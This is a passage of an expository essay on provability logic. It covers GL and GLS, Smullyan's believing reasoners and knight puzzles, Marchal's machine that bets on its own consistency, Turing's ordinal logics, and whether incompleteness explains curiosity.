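Kashima and Kato also record a well-known way of reducing questions about GLS to questions about GL. List the parts of a formula A that begin with □, and call them □B₁ to □Bₙ. GLS proves A if and only if GL proves

(□B₁ → B₁) ∧ … ∧ (□Bₙ → Bₙ) → A.

In the diagrams, A has to be true only at the worlds where these n reflection principles are true. Since a machine can decide what GL proves, it can also decide what GLS proves, and therefore which formulas belong to GLS but not to GL.

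The formula ◇⊤ expresses the reasoner's consistency. It is false at a dead end, where □⊥ is true, so GL doesn't prove it. In GLS, ◇⊤ can be written as ¬□⊥, whose only part beginning with □ is □⊥. GLS therefore proves it exactly when GL proves (□⊥ → ⊥) → ¬□⊥, which GL does because this is a tautology. So ◇⊤ is true, but the reasoner can't prove it.

The formula ¬□◇⊤ means "I cannot prove that I am consistent". Every formula that begins with □ is true at a dead end, including □◇⊤, so ¬□◇⊤ is false there and GL doesn't prove it. The test for GLS allows two reflection principles as assumptions, □⊥ → ⊥ and □◇⊤ → ◇⊤, but only the first is needed. It is equivalent to ◇⊤, and GL proves ◇⊤ → ¬□◇⊤, which is the second incompleteness theorem. GLS therefore proves ¬□◇⊤, so the reasoner can't prove its own consistency. Since GL doesn't prove ¬□◇⊤, the reasoner can't prove that it has this limit.

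Neither GL nor GLS proves the formula □p ∨ □¬p, "I can prove p or refute it". In a model where the starting world has arrows to two dead ends, with p true at one and false at the other, □p and □¬p are both false at the starting world, so GL doesn't prove the formula. The reflection principles □p → p and □¬p → ¬p are both true there because their conditions are false, so GLS doesn't prove the formula either. By Solovay's second theorem, some instance of the formula is therefore false, which means there is a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

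| Formula | Meaning | In GL? | In GLS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇⊤ → ¬□◇⊤ | If I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am | Yes | Yes |
| ◇⊤ | I am consistent | No | Yes |
| ¬□◇⊤ | I cannot prove that I am consistent | No | Yes |
| □p → p | If I can prove p, then p is true | No | Yes |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | If I can prove that I am inconsistent, then I am | No | Yes |
| □p ∨ □¬p | I can prove p or refute it | No | No |

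If a formula containing letters belongs to GLS but not to GL, all its instances are true, but PA fails to prove at least one of them. PA can still prove some instances of such a formula, such as the instance of □p → p where p is 0 = 0.

The reasoner can run these tests too, since they are mechanical. For each formula in GLS, it can prove that the formula follows from a finite number of reflection principles. If the formula isn't in GL, the reasoner can't prove at least one of those principles and would have to bet on it. A bet on consistency is enough for ◇⊤ and ¬□◇⊤, but not for □□⊥ → □⊥, which is false of the reasoner with PA + ¬Con(PA). That reasoner is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Bruno Marchal's account of a machine that bets on its own consistency starts from the difference between GL and GLS.

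### Smullyan's ladder of reasoners

The logician Raymond Smullyan turned these results into puzzles about people and their beliefs, first in a 1986 conference paper, *Logicians who reason about themselves*, and then in a book, *Forever Undecided* (Smullyan 1987). The book defines a series of reasoners who know more and more about their own beliefs. Smullyan writes BA for "the reasoner believes A, or will at some time", and the box can be read the same way here. Each type in the table has all the abilities of the types above it.

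| Type | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Believes every tautology, and believes B whenever it believes A and A → B |
| 2 | Believes (□A ∧ □(A → B)) → □B |
| 3 | Believes □A whenever it believes A |
| 4 | Believes □A → □□A |
| G | Believes □(□A → A) → □A |

Type 2 adds P2, type 3 adds P1 and type 4 adds P3. Smullyan shows that every type 4 reasoner knows it is of type 4, so defining a type 5 by adding this knowledge would be redundant. Each type 4 reasoner can therefore prove about itself whatever we can prove about all type 4 reasoners by propositional logic.

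Smullyan also names several attitudes that a reasoner can have towards its own beliefs:

- A *conceited* reasoner believes □A → A for every A. It thinks that it never believes anything false.
- A *modest* reasoner believes □A → A only when it already believes A.
- A *stable* reasoner believes A whenever it believes □A. If it believes that it believes something, it really does.

In these terms, Löb's theorem implies that a reasoner whose beliefs are the theorems of PA is modest. Smullyan proves that a type 4 reasoner is modest if and only if it is of type G, so type G reasoners know that they are modest. Saul Kripke, de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently found that a type 3 reasoner that believes it is modest is already of type G, a result Smullyan also presents. The derivation of P3 above contains the main idea.

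A modest reasoner that believes it is consistent is inconsistent, by the argument that derives Gödel's second theorem from Löb's. A stable reasoner that believes it is inconsistent (□⊥) also believes ⊥, so it is inconsistent too. Smullyan concludes that a consistent and stable reasoner of type G never decides whether it is consistent. If PA is sound, the reasoner with PA is an example. The reasoner with PA + ¬Con(PA) is of type G and consistent, but it isn't stable, so it can believe that it is inconsistent.

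A consistent, stable reasoner of type G can't believe that it is stable. If it did, it would believe □□⊥ → □⊥, so by modesty it would believe □⊥, and by stability it would believe ⊥, which would make it inconsistent. Stability is much weaker than soundness, but the reasoner can't prove that it has either.

Conceit also explains what would go wrong if GLS kept necessitation. The reflection principles in GLS are true of a sound reasoner. With necessitation, the reasoner would also believe them all, which would make it conceited.

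### The knight puzzle

Smullyan's best-known setting is an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A type 4 visitor who believes these rules meets a native, who tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the proposition that the native is a knight. By the rules, k is true if and only if what the native says is true, so the visitor now believes k ↔ ¬□k, which has the same form as the equivalence for Gödel's sentence G.

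Suppose the visitor also believes that he is, and will remain, consistent. He can then reason as follows:

1. k ↔ ¬□k. This is what the rules imply about the native's statement.
2. □k → □¬□k. If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will believe what he said.
3. □k → □□k. If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will also believe that I believe it.
4. □k → □⊥. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, I will have contradictory beliefs.
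5. ¬□⊥. But I will never be inconsistent.
6. ¬□k. So I will never believe that he is a knight.
7. k. That is what he said, so he is a knight.
8. □k. I now believe that he is a knight.
9. ⊥. Steps 6 and 8 contradict each other.

Steps 1 to 4 are harmless, and any type 4 visitor who believes the rules can take them. Without step 5 he gets only as far as "if I am consistent, he is a knight". If he stops there and is in fact consistent, he never believes k, so the native told the truth and is a knight. If he takes step 5, his belief in his own consistency makes him inconsistent, and he believes everything, including k, so the native spoke falsely and is a knave. Both conclusions about the native assume that the rules really hold.

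The trouble arises because step 5 covers all his beliefs, including step 5 itself. A visitor could more safely believe that the beliefs he had before meeting the native were consistent. He would then resemble the reasoner with T + Con(T), which trusts the old theory T but can't prove that the enlarged theory is consistent.

A reasoner with less self-knowledge needs a stronger belief about itself to go wrong, and the result can be less serious than inconsistency. Suppose a conceited type 1 visitor hears the same statement. From k ↔ ¬□k and □k → k he infers ¬□k, and then k. He believes that the native is a knight and believes that he doesn't believe it. Smullyan calls such a reasoner "peculiar". The visitor has a false belief about himself, but he needn't be inconsistent, because a type 1 reasoner may not be aware of what it believes. A type 3 reasoner is aware of what it believes, so it can't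 be peculiar without being inconsistent. A type 4 reasoner who hears the statement becomes inconsistent even if it believes only that it is consistent.

A belief about one's own beliefs can also be useful. In another puzzle, a doctor tells a type 4 patient that a cure will work if the patient believes it will. The patient trusts the doctor, so he believes □c → c, where c is "the cure will work". On the island a native then tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work", so he believes k ↔ (□k → c). From this he can prove □k → □c, and combining that with the doctor's claim gives □k → c. That is what the native said, so the patient believes k, notices that he believes it, and concludes c. He now believes the cure will work, so if the doctor was right, it will. The argument has the same form as the proof of Löb's theorem.

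Smullyan advises a visitor who wants to believe in his own consistency to refuse to believe the rules of the island. A reasoner with arithmetic has no such option, because it can prove an equivalence of this kind without meeting a native. De Jongh and Sambin proved in 1975 that GL can solve p ↔ A(p) whenever every p in A(p) lies inside a □. A solution is a formula B without p for which GL proves B ↔ A(B), and any two solutions are equivalent. For ¬□p the solution is ◇⊤, so every type G reasoner believes ◇⊤ ↔ ¬□◇⊤. For □p, the form of Henkin's sentence, the solution is ⊤. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem means that self-reference is in a sense unnecessary, because one can always replace the self-referring sentence with an ordinary statement about provability.

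### How believing differs from proving

Smullyan's visitor differs from a person in several ways that affect whether the puzzle shows that nobody can consistently trust their own mind.

The visitor never changes his mind. The puzzle stipulates that he keeps believing the rules of the island, though Smullyan adds that Smullyan himself and his readers would probably start to doubt them after reaching a contradiction. A person at step 9 could give up the rules, or the belief in step 5, and carry on, but the visitor can't. His beliefs include everything he ever believes, so once he has believed a contradiction he is permanently inconsistent, and he will come to believe every statement.

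The visitor also has unlimited time. He eventually believes every tautology, and there are infinitely many, which Smullyan admits implies "something like immortality". In later chapters Smullyan numbers the visitor's days, which never run out, and lets him remember what he believed on each. Smullyan can then turn Gödel's ω-consistency and Rosser's sentence into puzzles about what the visitor believes first. A person may hold contradictory beliefs for a lifetime without ever putting them together, but a limited lifetime wouldn't be much protection on the island, where the contradiction is only nine steps away.

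□ also differs from knowledge. Whatever a person knows is true, so logics of knowledge usually include □A → A as an axiom, while GL can't include it without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it misguided to compare the two notions or combine them in one system. Belief is closer to □ in this respect, because people can believe falsehoods. But provability in PA has an exact definition, while it is much less clear what a person believes, or whether people's beliefs satisfy conditions such as □A → □□A.

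Finally, the visitor either believes a statement or doesn't. If he instead gave his own consistency a betting price of 0.98, he would have no right to assert step 5, and the argument would stop at step 4. Step 4 gives □k → □⊥, and the converse holds because a contradiction implies everything. Since k is equivalent to ¬□k, he could still prove that k is equivalent to ◇⊤. To avoid a Dutch book, he would therefore have to price "this native is a knight" at 0.98 as well.

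## 1988 to 2017: Marchal's machine that bets on its own consistency

Smullyan's type 4 visitor becomes inconsistent if he believes in his own consistency while on the island. Bruno Marchal, a researcher at IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, proposed that a machine in this position can bet on its consistency instead. *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal, 2004) defines the bet in the language of GL, so its laws can be worked out exactly.

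### Interviewing the machine

Marchal calls his method an interview. Each question is a sentence about the machine's own proofs, and the machine answers yes by proving that sentence. He interviews only *self-referentially correct* machines, which never prove anything false about their own proofs. For present purposes, such a machine is a sound reasoner with enough arithmetic to satisfy the derivability conditions. Marchal acknowledges that there is no general method for identifying such machines, so he restricts his discussion to them.

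The machine never answers when the interviewer asks whether it is consistent, because it can prove neither ◇⊤ nor its negation. But it eventually proves ◇⊤ → ¬□◇⊤, "if I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am", which Marchal describes as the machine explaining its silence.

Marchal (2005), in the mailing-list post *Re: Lobian Machine*, says the interview is what logicians call the logic of provability. GL covers what the machine can prove about itself, and GLS adds the truths it can't prove. Marchal (2023), in *The Amoeba’s Secret*, an English translation of his memoir, calls GLS the machine's "guardian angel". Up to this point Marchal is using standard mathematics under new names.

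### Believing, knowing and betting

Marchal reads □p as "the machine believes p". As Marchal (2012), in *questions on machines, belief, awareness, and knowledge*, explains, provability can play the role of belief because □p → p is not a theorem. He then strengthens □p in three ways:

| Marchal's term | Definition | Short form here |
|---|---|---|
| Believe p | □p | □p |
| Know p | □p ∧ p | Know(p) |
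| Bet on p | □p ∧ ◇⊤ | Bet(p) |
| Correctly bet on p | □p ∧ ◇⊤ ∧ p | CorrectBet(p) |

Marchal writes the bet as □p ∧ ◇p, which GL proves equivalent to □p ∧ ◇⊤. If p is true at every world the arrows reach, and they reach at least one, then p is true at some world they reach. Conversely, if they reach a world where p is true, they reach at least one world.

Marchal takes the definition of knowledge as true belief from Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates considers and rejects it. The definition has a weakness when a machine has false axioms. Suppose the reasoner at the lock has the false axiom "the lower gate is shut" and uses it to prove "the lower gate is shut or the crew is ashore". If the crew happens to be ashore, the conclusion is both proved and true, but few people would call it knowledge. This case can't arise in Marchal's interviews because he interviews only sound machines, which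 have no false axioms.

For a sound machine, all four notions hold of exactly the same statements. Everything it proves is true, and it is consistent, so adding p or ◇⊤ to □p excludes nothing. GLS therefore proves that the four are equivalent. GL proves none of the equivalences, as three worlds in its diagrams show:

| World | □p | Know(p) | Bet(p) | CorrectBet(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dead end where p is false | True | False | False | False |
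| A dead end where p is true | True | True | False | False |
| A world where p is false, with one arrow, to a dead end where p is true | True | False | True | False |

Any two of the notions differ in at least one row, so the machine can't prove, as a general law, that they coincide.

The difference already shows up with 0 = 0. The machine can prove both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0), so it can prove that it knows that 0 = 0. But it can't prove Bet(0 = 0), because that would include a proof of its own consistency. For the same reason, it can't prove that it bets on any statement, although by Marchal's definition it bets on everything it proves.

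### Why a certain bet requires consistency

Marchal motivates the bet with thought experiments about copying people. He assumes that a sufficiently detailed digital copy of someone's brain could replace the original without the person noticing any change. Nobody can know how much detail is enough, so anyone who accepts such a replacement is betting that the doctor performing it has chosen correctly.

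In one of Marchal's thought experiments, a machine in Brussels scans a traveller and destroys the original, and two other machines use the scan to rebuild the traveller in Washington and in Moscow. Each copy finds itself in only one city. Marchal assigns a probability of ½ to each city, though he says his argument doesn't depend on this figure. A ticket on "I will be in Washington or Moscow" pays in both cities, so it looks certain to pay.

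Now suppose both receiving machines fail. "Wherever I arrive, it is snowing" is then true, because there is no place of arrival to be a counterexample. "Wherever I arrive, it is not snowing" is true for the same reason. A traveller who values a ticket at 1 whenever it pays at every place of arrival would spend 2 on a ticket on snow and a ticket on no snow, which together can never pay more than 1. To avoid this, the traveller must also require that there is at least one place of arrival.

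Proofs work the same way. Marchal identifies the traveller with a set of beliefs and each arrival with a way of extending it. A *maximal consistent extension* of a theory T contains all of T's theorems, includes either A or ¬A for every sentence A, and contains no contradiction. T proves p exactly when p belongs to every such extension. If T is inconsistent, it has no such extensions, so p and ¬p both vacuously belong to all of them. This case corresponds to a dead end in a diagram of GL.

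For Marchal, a certainty must be true everywhere and true somewhere. □p covers the first requirement, and adding ◇⊤ covers the second. If p has probability 1, then ¬p can't also have probability 1. Bets obey this rule, since Bet(p) → ¬Bet(¬p) is a theorem of GL. The corresponding formula for provability, □p → ¬□¬p, is not a theorem because it is false at a dead end.

Marchal also mistakenly writes that GLS does not prove □p → ¬□¬p. GLS does prove it, because GLS contains ◇⊤, which implies that p and ¬p can't both be provable. His motivation still holds, because the machine itself can't prove this formula.

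Bet(p) differs from an ordinary bet on p, in which p is the uncertain statement. Here the machine has already proved p but can't prove its own consistency. The definition requires only that the machine *is* consistent, not that it takes any attitude towards its consistency, so a consistent machine that had never considered the question would still "bet" on every theorem it proved.

The idea that the machine relies on its consistency comes from Marchal's interpretation. He associates the first-person point of view with a "bet on self-consistency". This bet may be unconscious most of the time, but it becomes conscious when a doctor proposes a digital brain.

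Bet(p) also differs from both kinds of bet introduced in the discussion of the lock. Adding ◇⊤ as an axiom would produce a different machine with more theorems, whereas the box in Bet(p) still refers to the original machine's proofs. Marchal reads Bet(p) as "p has probability 1", so it can't express a confidence of 0.98 in the machine's consistency.

### What the betting notion gains and loses

The next table shows which familiar laws GL proves for each notion, and therefore which laws the machine can prove in general about itself. X stands for the notion at the top of the column.

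| Law | □ | Know | Bet | CorrectBet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X(p → q) → (X(p) → X(q)) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X(p) → p | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| X(p) → ¬X(¬p) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X(p) → X(X(p)) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| X(X(p) → p) → X(p) | Yes | No | No | No |

Although the machine can't prove that it never proves a contradiction, the third law lets it prove that it never bets on one, because Bet(⊥) would require a reachable world where ⊥ is true. This guarantee about its bets shouldn't reassure anybody, since an inconsistent machine, by definition, never bets on anything.

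The fourth law is often called introspection. For □ it is the derivability condition P3, but for Bet it fails completely:

1. Bet(Bet(p)) is short for □(□p ∧ ◇⊤) ∧ ◇⊤.
2. This implies both □◇⊤ and ◇⊤.
3. GL proves ◇⊤ → ¬□◇⊤, the second incompleteness theorem.
4. GL therefore proves ¬Bet(Bet(p)), for every p.

So the machine can prove that it never bets that it bets. For example, a sound machine bets on 0 = 0 but doesn't bet that it does, because betting on that would require it to prove its own consistency.

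This explains how two notions can hold of the same statements but obey different laws. For a sound machine, □p and Bet(p) are both true or both false. But □□p means that the machine can prove □p, while □Bet(p) means that it can prove □p ∧ ◇⊤. The machine can't prove that □p and Bet(p) are equivalent, so neither can replace the other inside a box.

Löb's law, in the last row of the table, cannot hold for Know. Know(p) → p follows from the definition, so Löb's law would make every statement known. Marchal notes that George Boolos, Robert Goldblatt, and Alexander Kuznetsov with Alexei Muravitsky had already studied the logic of Know independently. The logic is called S4Grz, and it is the same whether one starts from GL or GLS.

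For each sentence p, the machine can express "I know p" as □p ∧ p, but no single arithmetical formula C(x) means "I know the sentence with code x". If there were one, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence k equivalent to ¬C(⌜k⌝). If the machine knew k, k would be true, so the machine wouldn't know it. So the machine doesn't know k, which means k is true. But the machine can follow this argument, so it proves k and therefore knows it, which is a contradiction. Marchal suggests that this might explain why people are reluctant to believe they are machines, but the theorem provides no evidence for this guess about human psychology.

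Bet does have an arithmetical formula, "x codes a provable sentence, and I am consistent", so a native on Smullyan's island could tell the machine, "You will never bet that I am a knight." The machine would then believe k ↔ ¬Bet(k). By the fixed-point theorem of de Jongh and Sambin, this equivalence has a solution without self-reference, □□⊥ → □⊥, which means "if I can prove that I am inconsistent, then I am". Löb's theorem makes □(□□⊥ → □⊥) equivalent to □□⊥, so the statement that the machine doesn't bet on the solution is equivalent to the solution itself. The solution is one of the truths in GLS that a sound machine can't prove, even if it assumes ◇⊤.

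### Bets that lose

A consistent machine can still bet on something false. If PA is consistent, then so is a machine whose axioms are PA + ¬Con(PA). This machine proves its own inconsistency, so by Marchal's definition it bets that it is inconsistent, and it loses. Consistency only rules out the extreme case in which every bet looks certain to win. A machine's bets are safe only if the statements it acts on are true.

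CorrectBet(p) deals with this problem by requiring p to be true, and Marchal's interviews avoid it by admitting only sound machines. Someone who relies on a machine's proofs therefore needs more than the bet on consistency. Marchal's informal writing can obscure this, because the 2005 post and the memoir define a consistent machine as one that proves no false propositions, which is the definition of soundness. The 2004 paper uses the usual definition of consistency.

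### Truths the machine can't assert

Marchal calls the formulas in GLS but not in GL unbelievable and non-communicable truths, because his machine believes and asserts only what it can prove. They include more than ◇⊤ and the reflection principles. If GLS proves p, it also proves ◇p, since a sound machine can't refute a truth. Starting from ⊤, this gives an endless series:

◇⊤, ◇◇⊤, ◇◇◇⊤, …

The machine can't prove any statement in the series, because each is false at a dead end. Each is stronger than the one before. ◇⊤ means the machine is consistent, while ◇◇⊤ means it can't prove its own inconsistency. The reasoner with PA + ¬Con(PA) satisfies ◇⊤ but not ◇◇⊤. Betting on ◇⊤ alone therefore doesn't commit a machine to the rest of the series.

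Marchal (2015) writes that machines can justify their own limitations and get some sense of what might be true beyond them. Marchal (2017) separates what a machine can deduce from what it can, in some sense, intuit. The 2004 paper uses "bet" more narrowly, for things such as the machine's own consistency, its consistent extensions and an artificial body. Marchal calls the bet on consistency "hopefully correct", which is the closest the paper comes to treating an unprovable truth as something to hope for.

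The test for GLS is mechanical, so the machine can print a list of laws that are true of it if it is sound. But Solovay's theorems give it no reason, or even a tendency, to accept the list. Saying that the machine "intuits" or "hopes" these laws is an interpretation.

### Curiosity and endless search

Two passages in the 2004 paper come close to the idea of an endless search, though the paper doesn't attribute curiosity or dissatisfaction to the machine. In a footnote, Marchal says machines of the kind he interviews can recognise the gap between proof and truth, and can even "explore the infinitely complex border of that gap". In the main text, he compares the knower (the machine as described by Know) to a "self-extending self", and relates it to the theory of consciousness of L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism.

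The footnote is about what the machine is able to do. A machine can be able to explore a border without wanting to, just as a chess program can be able to list all legal positions without ever starting. GL and GLS have no symbol for wanting, preferring or choosing a goal, so a motive to explore would have to come from elsewhere.

Some mathematics supports the comparison with Brouwer. Know(p) is true at a world if p is true there and at every world its arrows reach, so a diagram for Know is a diagram for GL with an extra arrow from each world to itself. One can stay at a world or move forward, but never return to a world one has left, and Marchal accordingly describes S4Grz as a logic of irreversible subjective time. In a finite diagram, though, one can move forward only finitely many times before reaching a world one can't leave, and one may stay at an earlier world instead.

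The memoir describes Marchal's own restless search. He writes that a childhood fear of death motivated his research from the beginning, and that at eight he was already asking the questions that led to it. He promised himself always to search for the truth, however frightening it might be. This explains why he studied these machines, and it doesn't depend on incompleteness.

### Reception

Marchal also argues that if people are digital machines, physics must follow from what machines can correctly say about themselves. In his 2017 paper, he claims that no other known theory fits both personal consciousness and quantum phenomena. The laws of Know and Bet don't depend on the hypothesis that people are machines or on these claims, because they are theorems about provability.

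Marchal defended his thesis in France in 1998, and it won a university research prize from the newspaper *Le Monde* that year. A seminar announcement from IRIDIA (2013) lists a 2010 book edition. His 2015 and 2017 papers appeared in *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology*, a peer-reviewed journal outside logic. Marchal wrote in his announcement of *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics* (2015) that the paper presents Vandenbussche's solution to the first open problem in the thesis, and that other problems remain open.

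The philosopher Tim Maudlin published an argument in 1989 that overlaps with one Marchal had published the year before. Each concluded that one can't hold both that the mind is a computation and that matter is fundamental. Maudlin rejected the first claim and Marchal the second. The argument doesn't show which of them is right, and Marchal accepts that a convinced materialist can read his work as a refutation of its starting hypothesis.

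*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) returns to the dispute about computation and matter that Maudlin's paper also addresses. It restates Marchal's argument about a program that runs all possible programs, and considers what follows if the physical universe is too small to run such a program. The dispute does not involve the definition of betting.

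## Does incompleteness explain curiosity and unending pursuit of goals?

Marchal described machines that can explore the border between proof and truth, but he gave them no motive for doing so. Alan Turing had already worked out what such an exploration would involve in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). The paper starts from the observation that Gödel's theorem shows every system of logic to be incomplete, but also indicates how to get a more complete one. Turing asked whether extending the system in this way without end would eventually solve every problem. The exploration requires knowledge that the reasoner doesn't have, and nothing in the mathematics makes a reasoner want to begin it.

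### Adding consistency statements forever

Let T₀ be the reasoner's theory T, and let each later theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) defines the sequence this way for any sufficiently strong T that proves no false sentence of the form "some number has this checkable property". Each theory is stronger than the one before because Tₙ₊₁ proves Con(Tₙ), and the second incompleteness theorem implies that Tₙ can't.

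The condition on T matters because PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but fails the condition, becomes inconsistent as soon as its own consistency statement is added. If T meets the condition, so does every later theory. Suppose T + Con(T) proved a false sentence A of the forbidden form. Then T would prove "T is inconsistent, or A". Both halves falsely claim that some number has a checkable property, and together they are equivalent to a single false claim of that kind, so T would already fail the condition. A reasoner that bets once on T meeting the condition therefore needs no further bet for any finite stage. Betting only on T's consistency would not be enough, because T₁ could still be inconsistent.

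The theory T_ω combines all the finite stages. Positions in the sequence are called ordinals, and ω is the first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on. T_ω proves Con(Tₙ) for each n separately, but it can't prove the general statement that every Tₙ is consistent. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a contradiction in T_ω would already appear in some Tₙ. Proving that every Tₙ is consistent would therefore amount to T_ω proving its own consistency. The next theory, T_ω₊₁, adds Con(T_ω), and the sequence continues through ω + 2, ω + 3 and far beyond.

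### How a description can contain the answer

The step after ω requires choosing a description of T_ω, because Con(T_ω) is a statement of arithmetic and must contain one. The description is in effect a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Many programs list the same axioms, but T may be unable to prove that they do. Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that the definition doesn't determine T_ω₊₁ until someone has chosen a notation for the ordinals.

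Turing proved that this choice can settle any question of a certain kind. Let A be any true sentence of the form "every number has the checkable property P". Then some description of stage ω + 1 gives a theory that proves A. A simplified version of his construction goes as follows:

1. Write a program S that lists the axioms of T and then the statements Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and so on. Before each new statement, S checks whether the next number has P.
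2. If S ever finds a number without P, it adds the axiom Con(S), which states that the theory S lists is consistent. The diagonal lemma allows S to refer to itself in this way.
3. Since A is true, S never finds such a number, and it lists exactly the axioms of T_ω.
4. T can't necessarily prove A. But it can prove that if A is false, S lists an axiom stating its own consistency, which makes S inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem.
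5. So T ⊢ ¬A → ¬Con(S), or turned round, T ⊢ Con(S) → A.
6. The next theory, S + Con(S), therefore proves A.

The proof depends on step 2 and doesn't use the statements Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and so on. Only someone who already knows that A is true can tell that S describes T_ω and not an inconsistent theory. Turing saw this and called his completeness theorem "of no value". His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then unproved. If it was true, the method would supply a proof, but anyone who accepted the notation would be assuming the theorem.

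No single description can settle all questions of this kind. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger note in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that a description that did would give a consistent theory with mechanically listed axioms that proved every true sentence of A's form. The theory's own consistency is one of those sentences, so the theory would have to prove it.

Turing also considered adding reflection principles □B → B instead of consistency statements alone, and conjectured that this would eventually yield every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, but proved that it holds for a stronger principle, *uniform reflection*, the principle that for every number n, if I can prove B(n), then B(n) is true. Unlike □B → B, uniform reflection covers all numbers at once. A theory may prove B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on without proving that B holds of every number.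 If it can also prove that each of these instances is provable, the next theory can use uniform reflection to conclude that B holds of every number.

Feferman's theorem has the same catch as Turing's, because its proof also uses descriptions that one can recognise as correct only by already knowing the truth in question. It also undermines Turing's hope of calling a theorem "deeper" if it needed a higher ordinal in his sequence. Pakhomov and colleagues show that, with a suitable computable ordering, a true sentence of the form "for every … there is … for every …" never needs more than ω + 1. The ordinal measures difficulty only if the notation is natural. Walsh gives an example in which PA has the ordinal ε₀, the one in Gentzen's consistency proof, and PA + Con(PA) has ε₀ × 2. Nobody has an exact definition of "natural" here, as *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*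 (2024) also acknowledges.

Feferman found infinite paths through the notations along which every truth of arithmetic eventually becomes provable. But according to Walsh, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths. A reasoner that could identify the path would therefore not need it to identify those truths.

Turing thought that choosing a notation requires "intuition", meaning spontaneous judgments that don't come from conscious reasoning and aren't always correct. He contrasted it with "ingenuity", the skill of arranging a proof so that its intuitive steps are hard to doubt. Given unlimited time, a patient search through all possible proofs can replace ingenuity, but not intuition. In Turing's system, judging that a notation is genuine is equivalent to judging that some statement about numbers is true.

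### A truth missing from every correct list

Emil Post found a simpler way to produce new truths without end. His *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944) numbers all the programs that list positive integers. Let U be the set of every n for which program n lists n. A machine can list the members of U by running all the programs side by side.

No program lists exactly the numbers outside U. Suppose program k lists only numbers outside U. If it listed k, then k would belong to U, which contradicts the assumption. So it doesn't list k, and k is therefore a number outside U that the program misses.

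Post called sets of this kind *creative*. For such a set, a mechanical rule turns any correct list of numbers outside the set into another number outside the set that is not on the list. Some program k lists every n for which a sound reasoner proves "n is outside U". Then "k is outside U" is true, but the reasoner can't prove it. The reasoner can add this truth as an axiom, but then a different program produces the longer list, and the rule gives another truth that the reasoner can't prove.

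For U, the rule consists only of looking up a program's number, which is less inventive than the name suggests. If the reasoner had wrongly proved "k is outside U", program k would list k, and k would belong to U, so a reasoner that keeps using the rule is relying on its own soundness. A machine that applied the rule every day forever would itself be following a program, so its entire list would still leave out some number outside U.

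### Four steps from incompleteness to curiosity

The idea that incompleteness explains curiosity can be written as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. There are always truths that the reasoner has not proved.
2. The reasoner knows this.
3. The reasoner values settling them.
4. So it never finishes.

Premise 1 is true, but it can mean two things. If it means that at any time some truths have *not yet* been proved, it doesn't depend on incompleteness. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but without multiplication has axioms that settle every question in its language. A reasoner with those axioms still always has infinitely many theorems left to prove.

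If premise 1 means that some truths are *unprovable*, it is Gödel's theorem. But then it seems to give the reasoner a reason to stop, since looking for a proof of its Gödel sentence G is a waste of time. The reasoner can't prove that it is, because a consistent T never proves ¬□A for any A. So a reasoner that stops only when it finds a proof, finds a refutation or proves the search hopeless will search for a proof of G forever. This is due to its stopping rule, since a reasoner with the same axioms and the rule "give up after a million lines" would stop.

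Premise 2 holds only conditionally. The reasoner can prove "if I am consistent, there is a truth I cannot prove", but a consistent reasoner can't prove its own consistency, so it can't drop the condition. It can bet that it is consistent, but then it is only as confident that there are truths it can't prove as it is in its own consistency.

Some consistent reasoners believe the opposite of premise 2. For instance, the reasoner with PA + ¬Con(PA) wrongly believes that it can prove every sentence. If curiosity came from knowing about unprovable truths, this reasoner would have no curiosity.

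One could rescue premise 2 by weakening it to "the reasoner knows that it has not settled everything *so far*". The reasoner can establish that by looking at the finite list of theorems it has produced, without assuming its own consistency. But a reasoner with Presburger's axioms, which are complete, can do the same. So premise 2 can be made unconditional only by removing its connection to incompleteness.

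Premise 3 doesn't come from logic. Like GL and GLS, Turing's sequence has no way to represent a motive. Turing acknowledged in a footnote to his remarks on intuition and ingenuity that he had left out the "most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others".

The philosopher Ilhan Inan makes a similar point about people in *Curiosity and Ignorance* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2016), writing that awareness of ignorance "is not a motivator". For example, someone who reads in a newspaper that the head of UEFA, the European football association, is under investigation may realise that they don't know who this is, what the charge is or what evidence there is, and then turn the page because they don't care about football politics. On Inan's account, awareness of ignorance arouses curiosity only when it comes with interest, and curiosity then produces a desire to know.

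Inan also doubts that curiosity always requires awareness of ignorance. He imagines an early human without language who has lost an axe. This person has no concept of truth or knowledge, but can picture the axe and think of it as being somewhere, and is bothered enough to look for it. Inan suggests that some might call this "proto-curiosity" and that animals and infants may have it too. If he is right, premise 2 is neither sufficient nor necessary for curiosity.

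His distinction between two kinds of curiosity narrows the argument further. Scientists who wonder whether there is liquid water on Mars want to know if a sentence is true. A detective who wonders who the murderer is wants to find a person, not to learn whether a particular sentence is true. Gödel's theorem concerns only sentences that a theory neither proves nor refutes, so even if it explained the first kind of curiosity, it would explain little about the second.

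Even with all three premises, the conclusion would need more support. A reasoner can value settling questions and still stop if each new answer takes more effort than it is worth. The truths that incompleteness guarantees, such as G, Con(T) and "k is outside U", are also rather specialised, and few people who are curious about the world are curious about them.

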